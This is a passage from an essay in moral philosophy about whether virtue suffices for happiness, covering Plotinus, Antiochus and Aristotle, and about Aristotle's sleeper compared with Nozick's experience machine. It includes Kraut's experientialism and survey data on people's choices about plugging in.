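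Plotinus also argues that if misfortune could reduce happiness, a man's happiness would rise and fall from day to day with the death of a child or the loss of some trivial possession. Aristotle had already answered this by distinguishing great misfortunes from small ones. Plotinus rejects the distinction because he thinks nothing human is great to someone who has risen above human affairs. Even if enemies drag the sage's sons and daughters into captivity, he says, the sage always knew that this could happen, and if the possibility did not make him unhappy, the event should not either. This argument is weak. Parents who know that their child might die can still live contentedly because they hope that it will not happen.

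Plotinus's position depends on his view of the self, in which grief affects only a lower part of the sage while his true self stays untroubled, like the light in a lantern during a storm. Someone who thinks that when a father grieves, his true self grieves has little reason to accept this.

### Antiochus's compromise

Antiochus of Ascalon, who died around 68 BC, tried to keep both the sufficiency thesis and the common belief that health and children are good. He belonged to the Academy, Plato's school in Athens, and Cicero studied with him there. None of his books survive, so we know his ethics mainly from Cicero's *On Ends* (*De Finibus*), where Cicero's friend Piso defends it in Book V.

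According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Antiochus seems to have confronted the Stoics with a dilemma. If health is indifferent, a wise person has no reason to choose it over illness, and virtue gives no guidance. If there is a reason to choose it, then health is good, and the Stoics have only given it another name. In *On Ends* III, Cicero's Stoic speaker compares the wise person to an archer who does everything possible to hit the target, but whose real end is doing this rather than hitting it. So a target can guide someone's actions even if hitting it adds nothing to how well they acted. Antiochus can still ask why a person should aim at health rather than illness. The Stoics answer that health accords with human nature, and he would reply that this is what makes it good.

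Antiochus holds that reason is the most important part of human nature but not the only part, so virtue is the chief good but not the only one. Virtue is enough to make a life happy (*vita beata*), but the happiest life (*vita beatissima*) also requires bodily and external goods. The father whose children drown is therefore still happy, but no longer as happy as he could be.

Cicero objects in *De Finibus* that this is inconsistent. If pain and the loss of children are evils, and a wise man can suffer them, then wisdom is not enough for happiness. He also finds it absurd to call someone happy but not happy enough, because nobody can be happier than a happy man. Piso asks him to suppose that two Romans, Metellus and Regulus, were equally wise. Metellus lived to see three of his sons become consuls and his three daughters married, while Regulus died in enemy hands from hunger and lack of sleep.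 Piso thinks Metellus was surely happier. He later adds that even Zeno would call Metellus's life preferable, though not happier, which seems to Piso only a difference in words. To the complaint that a life containing any evil cannot be happy, he answers that a cornfield is still a cornfield if it has some weeds in it.

Cicero's objection assumes that happiness does not come in degrees, although most people use the word as if it does. Aristotle gives this assumption some support in I.7, where he says that happiness makes a life lack nothing and that adding other goods would not improve it. If a life would be happier with living children, it seems to lack something without them. But Aristotle weakens that support in I.10 when he says that great good luck makes a life more blessed, so the objection applies to him too.

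Piso's cornfield raises a further problem, because a field with enough weeds eventually stops being a cornfield, whereas for Antiochus no amount of misfortune can make a virtuous life unhappy. He has to say that Regulus was happy while dying, the kind of claim Aristotle calls nonsense in VII.13. Long observes in *Academic Eloquence and the End of Cicero's De Finibus* that Cicero avoids deciding between Antiochus and the Stoics.

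### Is Aristotle's position stable?

In *Aristotle on Virtue and Happiness*, Annas argues that Aristotle develops ordinary beliefs about virtue and luck but leaves the problem they create unsolved, and that the Stoics and the Peripatetics then took opposite positions on it. Elliott is more critical. He finds it plausible both that happiness is virtuous activity and that it needs external goods, but thinks neither Aristotle nor his followers have shown how both can be true. He considers Daniel Russell's attempt the most sophisticated so far, but concludes that it fails too. He therefore argues that philosophers should either take Stoicism much more seriously or depart from Aristotle much more radically.

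If happiness is virtuous activity and the father can still act virtuously after his children's death, he should still be happy, as the Stoics say. But if losing them ends his happiness, then happiness apparently includes more than virtuous activity.

The best reply is probably that both statements assume a person either engages in virtuous activity or does not, whereas Aristotle thinks virtuous activity can fall short of its best. Hirji quotes an argument attributed to Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, which compares virtue with playing the flute. A flute player can play in good health, on the flutes he wants and with nothing troubling him, or in the opposite conditions, but only playing in good conditions is the goal of his art. Happiness can consist entirely of virtuous activity at its best and still require external goods, just as good flute playing requires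 a decent flute, although the flute is not part of the playing. Brown adds that the father can love his children for their own sake without making them part of his happiness, because valuing them properly is part of being virtuous.

This makes Aristotle's position consistent, but a Stoic will deny that the father's activity falls short if he does everything as well as anyone could. Brown thinks the disagreement then becomes largely empirical. The Stoics believe that a person can care about their children as virtue requires while merely preferring that they live. On Brown's reading, Aristotle thinks that human beings need stronger attachments, and that people who have them will lose some of their ability to act well if their children die.

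## Does the sleeper lack experience? A comparison with the experience machine

Sleep takes away experience, apart from dreams, as well as activity. In Cicero's *On Ends*, Piso says that we would think sleep contrary to nature if it did not rest and heal the body, because it deprives us of both our senses and our power to act. So people who agree that the sleeper is not happy could be thinking of either loss. Aristotle concludes that happiness is an activity, but someone else could conclude from the same example that it consists of conscious experience.

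### Kraut's experientialism

Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, takes the example in this second way. He suspects many readers agree with Aristotle because they assume a sleeper experiences very little. For the most part there is nothing it is like to be asleep, so a virtuous person who slept through life would get almost no good from being virtuous. Kraut says the same about other goods. Exploring ideas, feeling loved and having a sense of accomplishment make a life go well for someone, but knowledge, love and accomplishment do not in themselves.

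Kraut uses the name "experientialism" for the view that everything that makes a life go well for someone is part of their conscious experience. It differs from hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good, because it allows many kinds of good experience. For example, someone who looks forward to hearing a famous orchestra would be disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the sound.

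Aristotle gives this reading some support in IX.9. He says that people who see or walk also perceive that they are doing so, and that good people find life desirable because they perceive their own goodness. But he does not say there that the goodness consists in the perceiving.

The sleeper lacks both activity and experience, so Kraut needs a case that separates them. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, describes one from Kraut's later book, *The Quality of Life* (2018). A mathematician solves a difficult problem while asleep and remembers nothing on waking. Kraut thinks this excellent but unconscious activity does the mathematician no good, whereas Plotinus thought that activities are purer when the person doing them is unaware of them.

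Theunissen replies that the mathematician wanted to understand something, not to have an experience. If they can do nothing with the solution in the morning, they may never have understood it. If they did understand it, forgetting still prevents them from writing up the proof and discussing it with colleagues. She also objects that even if only conscious activities are good for us, it does not follow that their value lies in the states of consciousness they produce. She writes that pleasure in finishing something difficult is usually "the flower but not the fruit".

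A fairer version of the example would remove the forgetting. Suppose the mathematician sleepwalks to a desk, writes out the proof, and can follow every line of it the next day. They can carry on with their work, but they would probably feel that they had missed the best part. That supports Kraut's claim that experience matters, but not his claim that nothing else does, because finding a sound proof still seems better than finding a mistaken one that convinces them for the rest of their life.

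### Nozick's machine

We can test whether experience is enough by considering someone who has plenty of it and little else. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain through electrodes while they float in a tank. It gives them any experiences they choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences at a time and, while inside, do not know that none of it is happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after others.

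Nozick thinks that we would refuse, and gives three reasons:

- We want to actually write the novel or make the friend, whereas the machine only makes us feel that we have.
- We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has been in the tank for a long time is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind.
- We want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The sleeper has a good character but no experience or activity, whereas the machine user has rich experience but does nothing in the real world. Nozick would add that the user has no character either. Aristotle need not agree, since a brave person would presumably still be brave on their first day in the machine, though the virtue might fade.

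Nozick also imagines a transformation machine, which turns people into the sort of person they want to be. He thinks nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides our experiences and what we are like. Someone who used both machines could have perfect virtue and a lifetime of delightful experiences, as Aristotle's sleeper would if he had excellent dreams.

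In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick adds an example that doesn't involve a machine. He says few parents would wish their children a life whose satisfactions depended on deceptions the children never detected, such as critics who only pretended to admire their work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. He argues that we want contact with reality because it is valuable, and that it would be valuable even if we didn't want it.

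### Music, novels and other people

Kraut replies that illusion often does no harm. He imagines a three-year-old who chooses to taste chocolate cake in the machine for two years, and then chooses the same again every time she comes out. Her life is poor because it is narrow, and it would be equally poor if the cake were real. Someone who uses the machine to hear Bach's sonatas for solo violin hears every note as clearly as in a concert hall. Kraut thinks they are no worse off for being wrong about where the sound comes from.

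Kraut also compares the machine with reading fiction. People who read *Madame Bovary* become absorbed in someone who never existed, and they cannot change what happens to her. He argues that if a life in the machine is worthless because it lacks contact with reality, a life devoted to novels should be nearly worthless too, and he thinks only a philistine would accept that conclusion.

The music example is convincing, but the comparison with fiction is weaker. Readers know that Emma Bovary is not real, and they do not rely on her to love them back. A machine user who falls in love is mistaken about something they care about a great deal. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeff McMahan accepts that food, chess and music might be as good, or almost as good, in the machine. But he cannot accept that loving imaginary people is as good for someone as loving real ones. He admits he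 has no argument that would persuade someone who disagrees.

Theunissen thinks even music is a problem for Kraut. A listener can feel that they are following how a piece fits together when they are not. If Kraut says that only the feeling matters, the confused listener is as well off as the one who understands. If he says that understanding is a different experience, the machine cannot simply supply it, because the user has to succeed in understanding.

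McMahan's other objection concerns contented dementia. Suppose an intelligent woman has a stroke and lives for another year with a mind like a baby's, enjoying warmth and food. McMahan thinks this year could be bad for her, although a baby with the same experiences has a life worth living. If so, the difference is due to her past, which is not part of what she now experiences. Kraut holds that the adult and the baby are equally well off. But he also says there is good reason to hope to die rather than become such a simple organism, and McMahan doubts that Kraut can hold both views.

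Aristotle similarly says in X.3 that nobody would choose to have a child's mind all their life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. Kraut can explain most of this by saying that simple pleasures are worth very little compared with what an adult can experience. But if they are worth anything, the year should be slightly better for the woman than no year. McMahan's objection therefore depends on judging the year bad for her rather than just worth little, and he admits that he cannot explain why infancy is not also bad for someone who will later be a thinking adult.

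### Sleep with every pleasure

Two ancient texts describe sleepers who are much closer to Nozick's machine user. One is Aristotle's *Protrepticus*, a lost dialogue that D. S. Hutchinson and Monte Ransome Johnson reconstructed (2017), mostly from excerpts in the later philosopher Iamblichus. In chapter VIII of Iamblichus's own *Protrepticus*, a speaker argues that nobody would choose wealth, power and the wildest pleasures if it meant going mad. He then says that sleep is very pleasant but not worth choosing, even if the sleeper had every pleasure, because what appears to us in sleep is false and what appears to us awake is true.

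This is close to Nozick's point about contact with reality. The speaker does not complain that the sleeper does nothing. But we cannot simply attribute the argument to Aristotle, because Hutchinson and Johnson assign the speech to another character, Heraclides. The character they call "Aristotle" does value true opinion for its truth. He also says that life without perception is not worth living, which partly supports Kraut.

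Piso gives a different reason in Cicero's *On Ends* V.55. He says we would not want Endymion's sleep even if we expected the most delightful dreams, and would think it like death, because living things want to be active. Small children cannot keep still, and even beating does not stop them playing. The laziest adults want dice or conversation, and caged animals miss their freedom although they eat better than they did in the wild. Piso concludes that people would refuse a life of abundant pleasures but no action.

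He does not mention that the dreams are false, so his objection resembles Nozick's point about doing things. It also has a weakness that Nozick tries to avoid. Restless children and caged animals show that living things want to be active, but a defender of pleasant sleep could reply that Endymion has lost this want and is no worse off without it.

### Four people compared

The table compares three views. On the activity view, happiness requires people to exercise their virtues. On the contact view, it requires them to know and deal with the real world.

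| Person | Activity view | Experientialism | Contact view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleeper | Not happy: does nothing | Not happy: experiences nothing | Not happy: knows and affects nothing |
| Lifelong happy dreamer | Not happy: only seems to act | Happy, if the dreams are rich enough | Not happy: the dreams are false |
| Passive machine user | Not happy: only seems to act | Happy, if the experiences are rich enough | Not happy: the events are unreal |
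| Machine user who deliberates and chooses | Unclear: really thinks and chooses, but with no effect outside | Happy, if the experiences are rich enough | Mostly not happy, but may know some truths |

All three views agree about the dreamless sleeper, so Aristotle's example cannot decide between them. The happy dreamer is a better test of experientialism.

A passive user of the machine may not be possible. According to Theunissen, Kraut argues that there is no difference between having a thought and having the experience of having it, so if the machine makes someone feel that they are thinking about a violin sonata, they are thinking about it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, suggests that a machine could improve the options a user seems to have and let the user choose. Such a user is much more active than a sleeper, and it is less obvious what Aristotle should say about them.

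### Could Aristotle accept the user who chooses?

Courage and justice are hard to practise alone in a tank. Aristotle says in X.7 that a just person needs other people to treat justly, and in X.8 that complete virtue requires deeds as well as choices. A user who decides to give half their simulated fortune to simulated flood victims makes a generous choice but gives no one any money. The user also fails Aristotle's requirement that people know what they are doing.

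In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines a machine that connects many users to a single virtual world, where they make choices together, form relationships and achieve things. He doubts that the difference between a real and a virtual world would then matter to how well their lives went. Users could keep or break promises to each other, so justice seems possible, as it is between people who know each other only by letter. Courage seems possible only if users have something real to lose. Nozick also considers a shared illusion and finds it less objectionable, but still objectionable.

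Contemplation needs much less from the outside world. Aristotle says in X.7 that a wise person can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with colleagues. In the *Protrepticus*, the character "Aristotle" says that philosophers need no tools or special places, because thought reaches the truth equally well from anywhere in the inhabited world. A user who knew geometry before plugging in could keep thinking about it, and the theorems would still be true. But the user would have to be right about the theorems, because feeling that one understands a theorem is not contemplating it. Studying animals would be riskier, because the machine's animals might be nothing like real ones.

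So Aristotle could allow that this user is engaged in the best human activity, but he would probably still doubt that their life as a whole was happy. In X.8 he says that a contemplative person, as a human being who lives with others, chooses to act virtuously towards them. In IX.9 he says that nobody would choose to have every good thing if it meant being alone.

### What people say when asked

Aristotle and Nozick both rely on what they expect most people to think. Since 2010 philosophers have tested Nozick's expectation with surveys. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario.

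Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door, says that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to unplug. De Brigard told some students that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people valued reality above everything else, nearly all the students should have chosen to unplug.

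Weijers then tried to prevent a preference for the familiar from favouring either reality or the machine. He asked students what a stranger called Boris should do for his own good. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, but nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that people might value reality and still think Boris should choose the machine because it offered so much more pleasure. He made the two lives equally enjoyable and asked 81 people online. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers again asked people about themselves, and told one group that their family and friends had all entered their own machines and could not be reached.

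| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's machine (Weijers, 2013) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or go to prison (De Brigard, 2010) | 24 | about 87% |
| Stay in the machine or be rich in Monaco (De Brigard, 2010) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine (Weijers, 2013) | 77 | about 55% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Plug in yourself (Weijers, 2018) | 140 | 42% |
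| Plug in yourself, with family and friends already in machines (Weijers, 2018) | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard explains his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still lists it, along with risk aversion, as a possible reason people refuse to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites his finding that only 13% chose reality but omits that reality meant prison, which makes the bias look stronger than it is. The Monaco result is better evidence for the bias, since half the students turned down a life both real and luxurious. But they may have been attached to the people they knew in the machine rather than to the status quo. Weijers's later figures support this, because many more people plugged in once reality no longer contained their family and friends.

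Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some value. But he did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia considers a serious flaw. Rowland replies that he asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose real life said that it made no difference. A harder problem is that Boris gives up nothing to get reality in this version. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that adding benefits that require no sacrifice distorts people's judgement. Someone almost certain that reality did not matter would still have reason to choose it, in case it did.

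Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. This may mean that people dislike losing contact with reality more than they dislike artificial pleasure, though the difference may also arise because a pill is more familiar than a tank.

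Only one of these scenarios comes close to describing the user who really chooses. In an earlier version of the Boris survey, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made their own decisions, and 75 of 124 (about 60%) recommended the machine. When people in it only seemed to decide, 55% did. The difference is small and the figures come from separate groups, so they don't show that real choice mattered to the students.

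The Internet Encyclopedia reports that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored the instructions and rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers did this about as often as other people, and that their answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent. Bramble thinks such results don't defeat Nozick's argument, because we can ask directly whether plugging in is best for someone instead of asking what people would choose. But Weijers asked his students roughly that question about Boris, and they were almost evenly divided.

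These results should make us cautious about any argument that starts from what "no one" would say, including Aristotle's. But choosing between two lives is different from calling one of them happy. Someone might prefer the machine to prison and still think that neither life is happy, so the results do not show that people are wrong about the sleeper.

None of these experiments asked about the sleeper. A new experiment could ask one group whether a virtuous person who falls asleep at twenty and never wakes has a happy life. Other groups could read that the sleeper has delightful dreams, works out true theorems while dreaming, or wakes for an hour a day to help a neighbour. If the dreams made no difference to the answers but the hour of helping did, people would probably be judging by activity and not by experience.
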